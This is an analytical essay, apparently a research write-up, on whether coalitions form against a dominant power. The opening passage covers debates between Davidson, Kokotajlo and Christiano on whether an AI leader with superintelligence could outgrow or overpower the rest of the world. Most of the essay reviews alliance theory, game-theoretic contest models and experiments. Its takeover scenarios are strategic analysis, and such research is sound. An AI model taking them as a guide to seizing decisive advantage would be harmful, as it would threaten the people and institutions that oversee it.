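At today's growth rates, a two-year delay in copying the leader hardly matters. If output doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold in two years, and the same delay would leave the followers far behind. But if copying sped up in proportion to growth, the ratio of the leader's output to the followers' would stay the same however fast the leader grew.

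Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and disagreed with Davidson about leaks in a LessWrong comment, thinks copying would not speed up enough to keep pace with new products. Foreign engineers would still need about as long as before to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, he argued, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to become rarer, because few humans would know the secrets once AI systems did the research. He concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start, perhaps only months, and the others did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo.

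Davidson replied that if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying just as much, since copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that this holds only if the followers have similar AI, and he was imagining a leader that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Davidson expected other countries to have strong AI, either bought from American companies or from somewhat weaker Chinese systems. They agreed on much of the logic and differed mainly over how soon the followers would get comparable AI.

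Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much the leader needs others. Davidson argued that a company such as ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and work with the second-placed AI developer instead, which would help that developer partly catch up. Kokotajlo thought that a leader with superintelligence could get around ASML by hiring away its staff, buying from its suppliers or stealing its data. If Davidson is right, a coalition that includes the key suppliers can slow the leader down even when the coalition's own AI is behind.

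Kokotajlo had debated a similar question in 2019 with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but to move 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project could get far ahead, because others would copy it or form a coalition against it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed, arguing that a country 30 years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have taken over the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, he reasoned, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and technology projects often have leads that long.

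He doubted that a coalition could prevent this. If its members published their research, the leading project could combine it with its own secrets. If they tried to keep it secret, the leader would have many members to spy on, so secrecy would be much harder for the coalition than for a single company.

Christiano expected such a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which companies pay for access to each other's private inventions. A project that refused to sell its technology would earn less, so it could buy less compute and fewer of others' inventions, and would fall behind. This disadvantage would be greater if, as Christiano thought, AI progress depended mainly on compute, energy, data and other software, and less on the insights of a few exceptional people. He accepted that a major state could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that smaller actors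 such as companies could get that far ahead.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 30 ideas that its competitors lack is three years ahead if they find ten ideas a year, but less than four months ahead if they find 100 a year. At the faster rate, it would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

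Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This happens when every project keeps all its ideas secret, and it matches the formula for two economies with the same k. Public research acts like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration comes from this wind, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

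He still believed that faster progress reduces the lead a project needs, and that leads of that length are common. He also guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. His correction therefore matters most when many countries contribute to progress and share what they find, and much less to his later argument against Davidson, where one country's AI makes most of the discoveries and nobody else can see them. A coalition that is behind benefits from a large share of world research only if its members can use each other's results before the leader has advanced further.

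## Predicting who will join

The Soviet Union and the United States joined the coalition against Germany only after the Axis powers attacked them. A state may stay out of a coalition against a rival it fears because it hopes others will stop the rival, or because it has more pressing enemies on its borders. Some states expect to gain more from the rival's victory than from its defeat.

### Free-riding and buck-passing

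The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser gave the standard account of free-riding in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). If an alliance deters a common enemy, every member is safer, including those that paid nothing. Each state therefore weighs the cost of additional defence against the benefit to itself and ignores the benefit to its allies.

Suppose one large state and four small ones face the same rival, and each unit of defence costs 1. The first unit is worth 10 to the large state and 2 to each small one, the second is worth half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. The large state buys ten units, because the tenth is worth exactly 1 to it. An eleventh would be worth less than 0.2 to a small state, so the small states buy nothing. But the combined value to all five states covers the cost of every unit up to the eighteenth. The coalition gets little more than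 half the defence it should have, and the large state pays for all of it.

Olson and Zeckhauser found a milder form of this pattern in NATO, whose larger members tended to spend a greater share of their national income on defence in 1964. A coalition with one very large member will therefore probably form, though it may be too weak. If no member is large enough to achieve anything alone, the coalition may never form.

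Buck-passing also depends on how leaders expect a war to go. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), the political scientists Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder compared the European powers' behaviour before the two world wars. In 1914 leaders expected fast offensives to settle the war. A state that let an ally fall might soon face the enemy alone, so states followed their allies into the fighting. In the late 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union expected defenders to hold out for long, so each had reason to let another fight first. Potential coalition members that expect a long stalemate are therefore likely to wait, but they may misjudge how long they have, as they did before Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

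### More pressing enemies

Most theories of balancing assume that a state faces one important threat. *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (Frendem, 2016) objects that a great power usually has to worry about its neighbours as well as a would-be hegemon. If it joins a coalition against the would-be hegemon, it uses forces it could have kept to defend against its neighbours, and gives them the chance to ally with the would-be hegemon. Siding with the would-be hegemon protects it from its neighbours but makes hegemony more likely.

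In Frendem's theory, each state weighs these two risks. It balances if it can do so without much danger from its neighbours and bandwagoning would probably help the rival achieve hegemony. It bandwagons if balancing would leave it badly exposed to its neighbours and the rival seems unlikely to achieve hegemony anyway. When both choices are dangerous, it tries to combine them.

Britain was in this position in the 1930s. Germany threatened to dominate Europe, Italy threatened British control of Egypt and the Suez Canal, and Japan threatened Hong Kong and Malaya. Forces that Britain committed to Europe could not defend the empire. Hitler offered to guarantee the empire if Britain gave him a free hand on the continent. Britain tried to both defend the empire and oppose Germany, and suffered serious defeats from France to Burma. Frendem argues that this mixed strategy at least avoided giving Germany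 a free hand in Europe or leaving the empire totally vulnerable.

Frendem tested the theory on the European great powers between 1683 and 1913 and found that their behaviour matched it closely. He concludes that danger from neighbours, more than domestic politics, explains why states do too little against a would-be hegemon. To predict who will join a coalition, it therefore helps to list each potential member's other enemies. A state with peaceful borders may be more likely to join than one that fears the rival more but cannot move its army away from a hostile neighbour.

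### Siding with the rival for gain

Walt treated bandwagoning mainly as giving in to a threat, and found it rare. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) argues that this definition leaves out most cases, because states usually bandwagon to get something they want, whereas they balance to keep what they have. Balancing requires a serious threat, but an unthreatened state may still join the stronger side for a share of the spoils. Italy did so in June 1940, when it declared war on France after Germany had almost defeated it.

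Schweller calls this behaviour "predatory buck-passing", because the opportunist relies on someone else's attack just as a free-rider relies on someone else's defence. An observer who counts only the states that feel threatened will therefore overestimate the coalition. States unhappy with their borders or rank need separate attention, since the rival can offer them changes that a coalition defending the existing order cannot.

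Statesmen have long believed that success attracts followers. Schweller quotes Napoleon, who said that his power would fail if he did not feed it with new victories, and the Spanish minister Olivares, who warned in 1635 that the loss of Milan, Flanders or Germany would bring down the rest of the monarchy. Such beliefs are weak evidence of how other states behave, because they help leaders justify expanding or defending distant possessions. But if some followers joined for profit, their support should weaken once the rival starts losing.

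Leaders may also choose an ally to protect themselves at home. The political scientist Steven David called this "omnibalancing". A ruler who fears a coup or a rebellion more than an invasion may align with a hostile foreign power to deal with the enemy at home. Schweller thinks Walt's theory can account for this, since the ruler is still opposing the most dangerous threat. But omnibalancing still makes prediction harder, because an outsider can count a neighbour's tanks more easily than a ruler's domestic enemies. Walt also tested whether economic and military aid wins allies in the Middle East and found little support for the idea.

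### A game in which four of five must join

A simple game shows how these motives interact. Five actors face a rival, and at least four must join a coalition to stop it. Each actor that joins loses 2 points, whether or not the coalition succeeds. If it succeeds, all five actors gain 5 points, including any that stayed out.

| How many of the other four join | Actor's payoff if it joins | Actor's payoff if it stays out |
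|---|---|---|
| None, one or two | −2 | 0 |
| Three | 3 | 0 |
| Four | 3 | 5 |

Nobody joining is an equilibrium, meaning that no actor can do better by changing its choice alone. A single actor that joined would lose 2 and achieve nothing. Exactly four joining is also an equilibrium. Each of the four receives 3 and would get nothing if it left, because the coalition would then fail, while the fifth receives 5 and has no reason to join. All five joining is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could leave and receive 5 instead of 3.

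All five actors would prefer four joining to nobody joining, but each would like to be the one who stays out, so they must first settle who that will be. If they cannot agree, each has to guess what the others will do.

Suppose each of the others joins independently with probability p. An actor's own choice decides the outcome only if exactly three of the other four join, and the chance of that is

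4p³(1 − p).

This chance peaks at 42%, when p is 75%. Joining then has an expected benefit of about 2.1 (0.42 × 5), barely more than its cost of 2. Joining is not worthwhile if p is below about 68%, because the coalition will too often fail anyway, or above about 82%, because it will too often succeed without the actor's help.

Confidence can therefore collapse. If the actors believe that each has a 60% chance of joining, none has a reason to join, and the coalition disappears once they realise this. At the upper end, an 82% chance or so for all five is an equilibrium, since each is then indifferent between joining and staying out. Even then, the coalition fails about 23% of the time.

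Because the margin is so small, minor differences between actors can determine whether they join. If a hostile neighbour raises an actor's cost of joining from 2 to 2.2, the cost exceeds the expected benefit at every value of p. The same is true for an opportunist that values the coalition's success at 4 instead of 5, because its expected benefit is at most 1.69.

The number of members a coalition needs also matters. If only two actors face the rival and both must join, neither can free-ride. Each then does better by joining if the other is more than 40% likely to join. A coalition of two or three indispensable members should therefore form more readily than a large one that could spare any single member, even if the larger group has more resources.

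### Treaties that bind only once enough have signed

The actors can remove much of the risk with a treaty that takes effect only after four have signed. If too few sign, nobody has to contribute, so an actor can no longer lose 2 by signing when too few others do. The table shows how much an actor can expect to gain under each arrangement by joining or signing rather than staying out.

| Chance that each other actor joins or signs | Gain from joining without a treaty | Gain from signing the treaty |
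|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.77 | 0.13 |
| 50% | −0.75 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 90% | −0.54 | −0.44 |

An actor does better by signing if each of the others signs with a probability between zero and about 86%. Pessimism about the others is therefore no longer a reason to hold back, although an actor loses nothing by refusing if nobody else signs. An actor that expects all four others to sign would still prefer to free-ride by staying out. If all five sign with a probability of 86%, none gains by changing, and the treaty takes effect about 85% of the time. The best such equilibrium without a treaty succeeds 77% of the time.

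A treaty that required all five signatures would end free-riding, since nobody could enjoy its benefits from outside, but it would also give every actor a veto. Whether to require every signature depends on whether free-riding is more likely than having one actor that does not want the coalition to succeed.

Treaties often take effect only when their members reach a certain combined size as well as a certain number. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States declined to ratify it, Russia's ratification in 2004 brought it into force. A size threshold suits a coalition against a dominant rival because many small members may add little strength. A proposed treaty on AI also has an entry threshold.

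The calculation assumes that signatories will contribute once the treaty binds them, which governments cannot always guarantee. It also assumes that the rival will wait while they sign, but a rival that can see who has signed has good reason not to wait.

### Balancing on land and at sea

The historical record gives a rough idea of how often great powers have joined forces. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined alliances between great powers over five centuries, beginning in 1495. They measured land power mainly by army size and sea power by navy size, then checked whether other great powers allied against the leading one.

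Great powers often formed coalitions against a dominant land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the wider world. As naval strength became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against that state became fewer and smaller. Great powers were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it, and those alliances were larger.

*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reported that great powers had systematically balanced against the leading land power in Europe when it came close to hegemony, but not when it was weaker. A coalition is therefore more likely when its members need it most, but it may form very late.

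Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do, in a passage reprinted in the American Power blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010). A large army can cross a border, occupy territory and replace a government, while a navy mostly protects trade. The leading sea power is usually the leading economy, and other states may resent its terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more. They may even want the sea power's help against a nearby land power, access to its markets or a share of the spoils when it wins.

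*By Land or by Sea* (2025) adds a domestic reason why continental powers alarm their neighbours. Authoritarian rulers on land need a powerful enemy to justify repression, so they manufacture threats that lead to more wars. States protected by an ocean can concentrate on becoming richer. This contrast helps explain the general pattern, but it oversimplifies individual cases. Britain was a sea power, yet it conquered much of the world outside Europe. The statistical finding concerns how great powers treat each other, and weaker peoples had much more to fear from navies than great powers did.

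David Blagden, a scholar of international security, challenged the finding in a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson. Water has protected Britain and the United States from other great powers and also limited their ability to invade, so geography might explain the lack of coalitions better than any special quality of sea power. Blagden also objected that a study of alliances misses states that respond by building up their own forces. A state can often keep a superior navy away from its coast far more cheaply than it could build a navy to match, so it may not need allies.

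Levy and Thompson kept to their conclusion, and Levy (2022) still summarised the research in the same terms. Their article already allowed for part of the argument about geography, since it treats a sea power's limited ability to invade as a main reason why others do not fear it. They also held that sea powers want markets rather than the territory of other great powers. Their main question was when coalitions form, and a state that builds up its arms alone has not joined one.

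Parent and Rosato (2015) support Blagden's point about armaments. In *Balancing in Neorealism*, they found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing through alliances but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. The two findings can be reconciled because most of those two centuries passed without a near-hegemon. Rising military budgets show that states feel threatened, but they are much weaker evidence that those states will fight for each other.

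Coalitions against a leading sea power sometimes form. During the American War of Independence, France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain, and Frendem thinks they threatened its existence. None of the three could have done so alone. Each had its own quarrel with Britain, and Britain had no major ally on the continent to distract them.

### Eight systems outside modern Europe

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) uses eight cases from outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years, to test whether balancing is a general tendency. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), tests the claims that states usually respond to a threat of hegemony by balancing and that, as a result, most international systems contain several great powers instead of one dominant state.

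The cases range from the Assyrian empire, which dominated the Middle East between 900 and 600 BC, to East Asia between 1300 and 1900. They also include the Greek cities' response to Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Americas before and after European conquest, and Qin's conquest of China. Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that the evidence contradicts any theory predicting a general tendency towards balance. Some threatened states did balance, but often too late or too weakly, and hegemony was a common result.

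Free-riding was one reason, and uncertainty about which state posed the greatest danger was another. Wohlforth and colleagues also emphasise two conditions that most theories of balancing leave out. A conqueror's success depended on whether it could govern its conquests and use their resources to grow stronger. Dominance also lasted longer when no new power could enter from outside the system. An observer should therefore ask whether the rival grows stronger with each gain, as well as whether its opponents are willing to resist.

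Eight cases cannot establish how often balancing fails in general, particularly since scholars remember the ancient world largely through its empires. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three other ancient systems, each with three great powers: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth century. In these systems, the two weaker powers usually did ally against the strongest. This fits the two-member game, in which each member knows that nobody else can take its place. But when one of the three powers suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race each other to prey on it.

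In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed the evidence from four books. His blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarised his verdict that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive, but a weak version might. The weak version keeps the idea that states care about relative power but drops the claim that their efforts will produce a balance. It is also the safer assumption when forecasting a coalition, because a dangerous rival gives other states a motive to join, but the obstacles may still outweigh it.

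### The missing coalition against the United States

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was much stronger than any other state. Waltz and the political scientist Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would soon rise to oppose it. Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, conceded that this had not happened and gave three reasons. First, other major powers had incentives to align with the United States as well as to oppose it. Second, Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that limited what they could do. Third, opposing a state that already dominates is harder than stopping one that is still rising.

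William Wohlforth, who also led the study of the eight cases, and Stephen Brooks saw a more basic problem. Wohlforth argued that beyond some concentration of power, opposing the strongest state becomes "prohibitively costly", and that the United States had passed this point. The idea resembles Fiammenghi's absolute security threshold, but a state can pass Wohlforth's point without being able to defeat all the others together, as long as none of them is willing to take on the burden of organising them. In the threshold game, this corresponds to a cost of joining above 2.11.

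Layne accepted that the United States was a hegemon but expected its dominance to be temporary. He thought other states would always have strong incentives to offset so much power, even if they did not fear an attack. He also doubted that they saw the United States as benevolent, and argued that its efforts to prevent new rivals made it look more threatening. In 2006 he suggested that China's rise might gradually be fulfilling the prediction.

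Part of the disagreement was over what counts as balancing. Some scholars used the term "soft balancing" for efforts to restrain the United States through diplomacy, international institutions and law. Layne described two other kinds. In "economic prebalancing", a state postpones its arms build-up until it has closed the economic and technological gap. He interpreted China's policy this way. In "leash-slipping", a state that does not fear attack by the hegemon builds up its forces to follow an independent foreign policy.

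Brooks and Wohlforth replied in 2005 that ordinary motives better explained the supposed cases of soft balancing. Russia sold weapons to China, for example, because its arms industry needed customers. Kaufman and colleagues report that other critics similarly found soft balancing "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". The critics have the stronger argument, because if every disagreement with the United States counts as balancing, no evidence could show that balancing had not occurred. Economic prebalancing raises a different problem, since a country that only wants to become richer behaves in much the same way for many years.

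Levy and Thompson offered another explanation for the missing coalition: the United States is a distant sea power that does not threaten to conquer other great powers. The Heritage Foundation's *Thinking About a Day Without Sea Power* combines this with Wohlforth's argument. It suggests that many countries neglected their navies either because they trusted the United States to keep the peace or because they thought a challenge was futile. Both motives lead to the same behaviour while American power is overwhelming, but as it declines, states that held back only because a challenge seemed futile should start to combine, while states that felt safe should not.

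Events since 2006 provide a partial test. China has become far stronger, and in February 2022 it announced a "no limits" partnership with Russia, though the two did not promise to defend each other. This is closer to balancing than anything in the 1990s. It fits both Layne's expectation of delayed opposition and Wohlforth's argument that opposition depends on what states stand to lose by it. But most of the other rich, capable states remained American allies, which neither theory of power explains well on its own. Frendem's theory helps explain why. Japan and the countries of eastern Europe have powerful neighbours, while the United States is an ocean away, and joining a coalition against it would leave them more exposed to those neighbours.

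Scholars still disagree about how dominant the United States remains. Frendem wrote in 2016 that the world was returning to several great powers. Brooks and Wohlforth disagreed in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), arguing that the United States still stood at the top, though its lead had shrunk. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, describes the dispute as between "primacists", who consider American hegemony stable, and "restrainers", who expect pursuing it to exhaust the country and provoke opposition. Realists also disagree about China, as Walt discussed on the International Security Podcast (2025) in connection with his article *Hedging on Hegemony*.

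Europe's recent rearmament fits Walt's emphasis on proximity and intentions, since Russia is close and has invaded Ukraine. But Walt noted in the Quincy Institute's *Why Europe Can't Get Its Military Act Together* (2024) that Europe might need ten years or more to develop sufficient forces of its own, which is why committed supporters of the alliance wanted to keep the United States involved. American protection allowed European states to pass the buck for years, which made that protection harder to replace.

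By 2026 Germany was making up for some of the delay. According to *Europe's Next Hegemon* (2026), it spent more on defence in 2025 than any other European country, and its military budget ranked fourth in the world, just behind Russia's. Germany expects to spend $189 billion in 2029, more than three times as much as in 2022. Europeans have largely welcomed this as a defence against Russia, but the essay warns that they may come to regret it. Germany's new forces strengthen the coalition against Russia but could also give Germany's neighbours a second power to worry about.

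## Sharing the gains and the effort

Free-riding continues after a coalition forms, and members who beat the rival may then fight each other over the gains. In the simplest economic models, these two problems leave two actors worse off as allies than if each fought alone. Yet alliances are common, which economists call the alliance formation puzzle. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, point to revolutions such as the French, Mexican and Russian, in which the winning coalition almost always broke up and its members fought each other.

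### Three players and one prize

Economists usually study the puzzle with a contest model called the lottery contest. Each player decides how much effort to spend, and its chance of winning the prize equals its share of the total effort, as if each unit bought one lottery ticket. Losers do not get their effort back. If the prize is worth V, a player spends x and all players together spend X, that player expects to gain

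V × (x ÷ X) − x.

Suppose three equal players, A, B and C, each fight for themselves over a prize worth V. Each player adds effort until another unit would raise their expected winnings by only one unit, which happens when V(X − x) ÷ X² = 1, where x is the player's own effort and X is the total. Since X = 3x, each player's effort is 2V/9. Each wins a third of the time and has an expected net gain of V/3 − 2V/9, or V/9. Their combined effort equals two-thirds of the prize's value.

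Suppose A and B ally against C, knowing that if they win they will fight each other for the prize. As equals in that later fight, they would spend V/4 each, so each would expect V/2 − V/4 = V/4. Beating C is therefore worth only V/4 to each ally, while winning is worth V to C. With equal costs, the two sides' chances of winning are in the same ratio as these values, so the alliance wins only 20% of the time. The allies spend V/25 between them and C spends 4V/25. Each ally expects 0.05V − 0.02V = 0.03V, about a quarter of what it would expect in a three-way fight. C expects 0.64V, nearly six times what it would expect in that fight.

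A binding agreement to split the prize equally removes the allies' later fight over it. Victory is worth V/2 to each ally, and the alliance wins a third of the time. The allies spend V/9 between them, and each expects V/6 − V/18 = V/9, no more than it would fighting alone. Free-riding still holds them back, since each ally receives only half the benefit of its effort. If they also set their effort jointly, they behave like a single player that values the prize at V. They win half the time and expect V/8 each.

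### A rival that fights more cheaply

A dominant rival can usually fight at lower cost than its opponents. The table compares an equal rival with one whose effort costs half as much per unit.

| What A and B do | Each expects, equal rival | Equal rival wins | Each expects, stronger rival | Stronger rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight separately | 0.111V | 33% | 0.04V | 60% |
| Ally, then fight over the prize | 0.03V | 80% | 0.015V | 89% |
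| Ally with a binding equal split | 0.111V | 67% | 0.06V | 80% |
| Ally with a binding split and joint effort | 0.125V | 50% | 0.056V | 67% |

A binding agreement on how to split the prize raises each ally's expected gain against the stronger rival by half, from 0.04V to 0.06V. But the rival wins 80% of the time, up from 60% when all three fight separately. The allies gain because they stop competing with each other and cut their combined effort from 0.32V to 0.08V. An alliance can therefore benefit its members without checking the rival, so the members' effort is better evidence of a check than a signed treaty.

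Setting effort jointly lowers the rival's chance to 67%, but it leaves each ally slightly worse off than agreeing only on the split would. When the allies put in more effort, the rival does too, and it has the resources to do so. The allies may therefore prefer to agree on the split and let each member choose its own effort.

Dividing the prize in proportion to effort would do more to stop the rival than an equal split. Each ally's expected share of the prize would equal its share of everyone's effort, as it does when fighting alone, so it would fight as hard as it did alone. The stronger rival's chance of winning would return to 60%. But each ally's expected gain would also return to 0.04V, so the allies would prefer the equal split.

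The example leaves out one of the main reasons states form coalitions, which is that each is safer if the rival loses, whoever takes the prize. Suppose this safety is worth V/2 to A and V/2 to B. An alliance that expects a later fight then beats an equal rival 43% of the time, up from 20% without it, because victory is worth 0.75V to each member. Even so, A and B would stop the rival more often by fighting separately, since one or the other would win 75% of the time. In a lottery contest, fear of the rival makes allies try harder but does not give them a reason to combine.

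### What can make an alliance pay

These results do not depend on the particular numbers. Esteban and Sákovics let the players differ in strength and assumed that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. They found no distribution of strength at which two of three players would both choose to ally if they had to fight each other later. The outsider always gained from such an alliance. With three equal players and a prize worth 1, a player expects 0.15 in an alliance and 0.22 alone. The gap narrows when the allies have similar aims, but it closes only when they want exactly the same outcome.

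Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, treated each player's strength as fixed, so that nobody could free-ride. He found that two players ally against a third only if pooled strength has increasing returns, meaning that it counts for more than the sum of its parts. Lanchester's square law has this property. Suppose a rival has strength 3, its two opponents have 2 each, and chances are proportional to the square of strength:

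- If all three fight separately, the rival wins 53% of the time and each opponent 24%.
- If the opponents combine, they beat the rival 64% of the time, and each ends up with the prize 32% of the time after an even fight between them.
- If one opponent joins the rival instead, the pair nearly always wins, but that opponent ends up with the prize only 27% of the time, because it must then fight the rival.

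The two weaker players do best by allying with each other, which matches Skaperdas's finding that alliances tend to form against the strongest player. Their alliance also makes the strongest player less likely to win. If chances were proportional to strength, each weaker player would get the prize 29% of the time with or without the alliance.

When players can choose their effort, allies free-ride again, and the advantage from pooling must be much larger. In the example with three equal players, allies who later fight each other over the gains are better off only if each unit of their effort counts for more than five of the rival's. If they are bound to an equal split, any advantage makes them better off. But each allied unit must still count for more than four of the rival's to push the rival's chance of winning below one in three, its chance when all three fight separately.

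Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, showed that budget limits of an intermediate size can also outweigh the disadvantages of allying. A limit caps how much former allies can waste on fighting each other. If no player in the lottery contest could spend more than 0.05V on any one fight, the later fight would be worth 0.45V to each ally, up from 0.25V. The cap narrows the gap between allying and acting alone but doesn't close it, since each ally expects 0.25V overall, compared with 0.28V alone. Even so, states near the limit of what they can raise may have less to fear from their partners than rich states with plenty in reserve.

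### Who allies in the laboratory

Experiments show how far people behave as these models predict. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, had 231 people in Munich, mostly students, play lottery contests in groups of three for a prize of 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. In some rounds the computer decided whether two of the players, A and B, would be allies. In others A and B voted, and a random draw settled any disagreement. Allies who won split the prize equally, so in theory A and B had no reason to prefer either arrangement. To give them one, the researchers charged them five tokens each for allying in some sessions and for standing alone in the rest.

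Players voted to ally 63% of the time when they had to pay to stand alone, and still 49% of the time when they had to pay to ally. Many people evidently like having an ally even when it costs them a little.

Allies also free-rode less than predicted. Each was predicted to spend about 25 tokens, but allies paired by the computer spent 52 on average, and those who had voted on whether to ally spent 63. This extra effort barely raised their chance of winning, because the lone rival also fought harder. Alliances formed by vote won 48% of the time and those imposed by the computer won 47%, while the average payoff fell from 47 tokens to 40.

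Players who spent the most when fighting alone were the least inclined to ally. They had good reason, because when an alliance paired a player who had voted against allying with one who had voted for it, the reluctant player spent 87 tokens and the willing one 50. Herbst and colleagues compare such players to Schiller's Wilhelm Tell, who refuses to join the Swiss confederates because a strong man is strongest alone. The member a coalition most needs may stay out for the same reason, even if it fears the rival as much as the others do.

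Joint defence can work better than joint attack. In the game in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, an attacker picks the weakest of several targets. Separate defenders each try to avoid being the weakest, and their spending wastes most of the value of what they are protecting. Theory predicts that an alliance saves them money but lets more attacks succeed. In the laboratory, allies did save money, but the attacker succeeded less often.

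### After the victory

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) compared allies who would split the prize equally with allies who would have to fight each other for it. It also included pairs of strangers who had never been allies and fought over the same prize. According to the Max Planck Society's summary (*Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window*, 2012), two allies who knew they would share the prize together put in only half as much effort as the lone rival, as theory predicts. Allies who expected a later fight put in even less. When that fight came, former allies fought each other harder than strangers did.

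An earlier draft of the study, with 240 participants, found neither effect. The prospect of a later fight did not reduce effort, and former allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did. In both versions, having fought side by side did not make the winners noticeably gentler with each other.

In those contests the winners had to fight. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, gave 282 participants a choice. If the allies won, each could accept a fixed division of the 450 tokens or demand a fight for all of them, and one demand was nearly always enough to start the fight. In theory, a fight is worth a quarter of the prize, so nobody should reject a larger share.

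| Arrangement between the allies | Winning alliances that fought |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 24% |
| Equal split, with private statements of intent | 28% |
| Equal split, with public statements of intent | 25% |
| 70% to one ally and 30% to the other | 55% |

Under the unequal division, a random draw after the victory decided which ally got the larger share. The player offered 30% could accept 135 tokens or fight. Former allies who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, so fighting earned a player only about 60 tokens on average. Many players still rejected the 135 tokens. Allies seem to have expected this conflict, because each spent about 17 fewer tokens against the rival when the division was going to be unequal, even though their expected share before the draw was still half.

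In 89% of cases, players publicly declared that they would split the prize, yet winning alliances broke up about as often as when nobody had declared anything. Declaring an intention to fight, however, led the partner to cut its effort against the rival by about 31 tokens. Players who had contributed more than their partner were also more likely to demand a fight, so free-riding during the contest can cause conflict between the allies afterwards.

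These players were anonymous and changed partners every round, so breaking a promise had no later consequences for them. States deal with the same neighbours for decades and have more reason to protect their reputations. They also compete for much larger prizes, which may be harder to give up.

### Making a division hold

A coalition does best to agree on how to divide the gains before it wins, while no member holds them yet, but it needs some way to enforce the agreement. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports experiments in which one side could offer the other a payment to avoid a fight. Binding offers reduced conflict, though 30% of those who received one turned it down. States have no court that can make such offers binding, so they need other ways to enforce their agreements.

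One option is to choose a division that no member could improve on by fighting. In a lottery contest between two equal allies, any split that gives each more than a quarter should hold, though the Munich players' behavior suggests leaving a wide margin. If one ally is stronger, the range shifts. An ally whose effort costs a third as much as its partner's could expect 56% of the prize from a fight, so it would gain by breaking an equal split. An agreement that suits every member at the start may therefore fail if one grows much faster than the others during the struggle.

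Members can also divide gains as they win them, so that less remains to fight about at the end. This works better for territory or money than for a prize that arrives all at once, such as control of a new technology. Another option is for members to put up collateral that they lose if they break the agreement.

Wartime allies have often agreed on shares beforehand. In February 1917, Russia promised France a free hand in the Rhineland in return for gains in Poland, but revolution took Russia out of the war before the agreement could be carried out. At Yalta in 1945, the United States offered the Soviet Union gains in Manchuria for joining the war against Japan. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland by agreement in 1939, but less than two years later Germany attacked the Soviet Union in pursuit of much larger gains.

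### Do victors usually fall out?

Waltz and Walt held that winning coalitions tend to break up. Walt's examples include Austria and Prussia after they defeated Denmark in 1864, Britain and France after the First World War, and China and Vietnam after the American withdrawal. In *Victims of Success*, the political scientist James Davis tested this claim against the great-power coalitions that won wars between 1814 and 1945, and concluded that winning partners rarely fall out.

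| Coalition | What followed |
|---|---|
| Against Napoleon | The four victors renewed their alliance in 1815 and admitted France in 1818 |
| Against Russia in the Crimea | Austria, Britain and France signed a joint guarantee of the peace in 1856 |
| Austria and Prussia against Denmark | They divided the conquered duchies in 1865 and went to war with each other in 1866 |
| Britain and France in the First World War | They quarrelled over German reparations, then signed the Locarno agreements with Germany in 1925 |
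| Against Germany in the Second World War | The Soviet Union and its Western allies became enemies within a few years |

Of these cases, Davis accepts only the Allies' split after the Second World War as a good fit for the theory that victors turn on each other. Even then, the Allies managed to divide Germany, and he argues that the decisive dispute was over Stalin's refusal to allow free elections in eastern Europe. He likewise attributes the 1866 war between Austria and Prussia to a deeper conflict over who would unite Germany, not to their dispute over Schleswig and Holstein.

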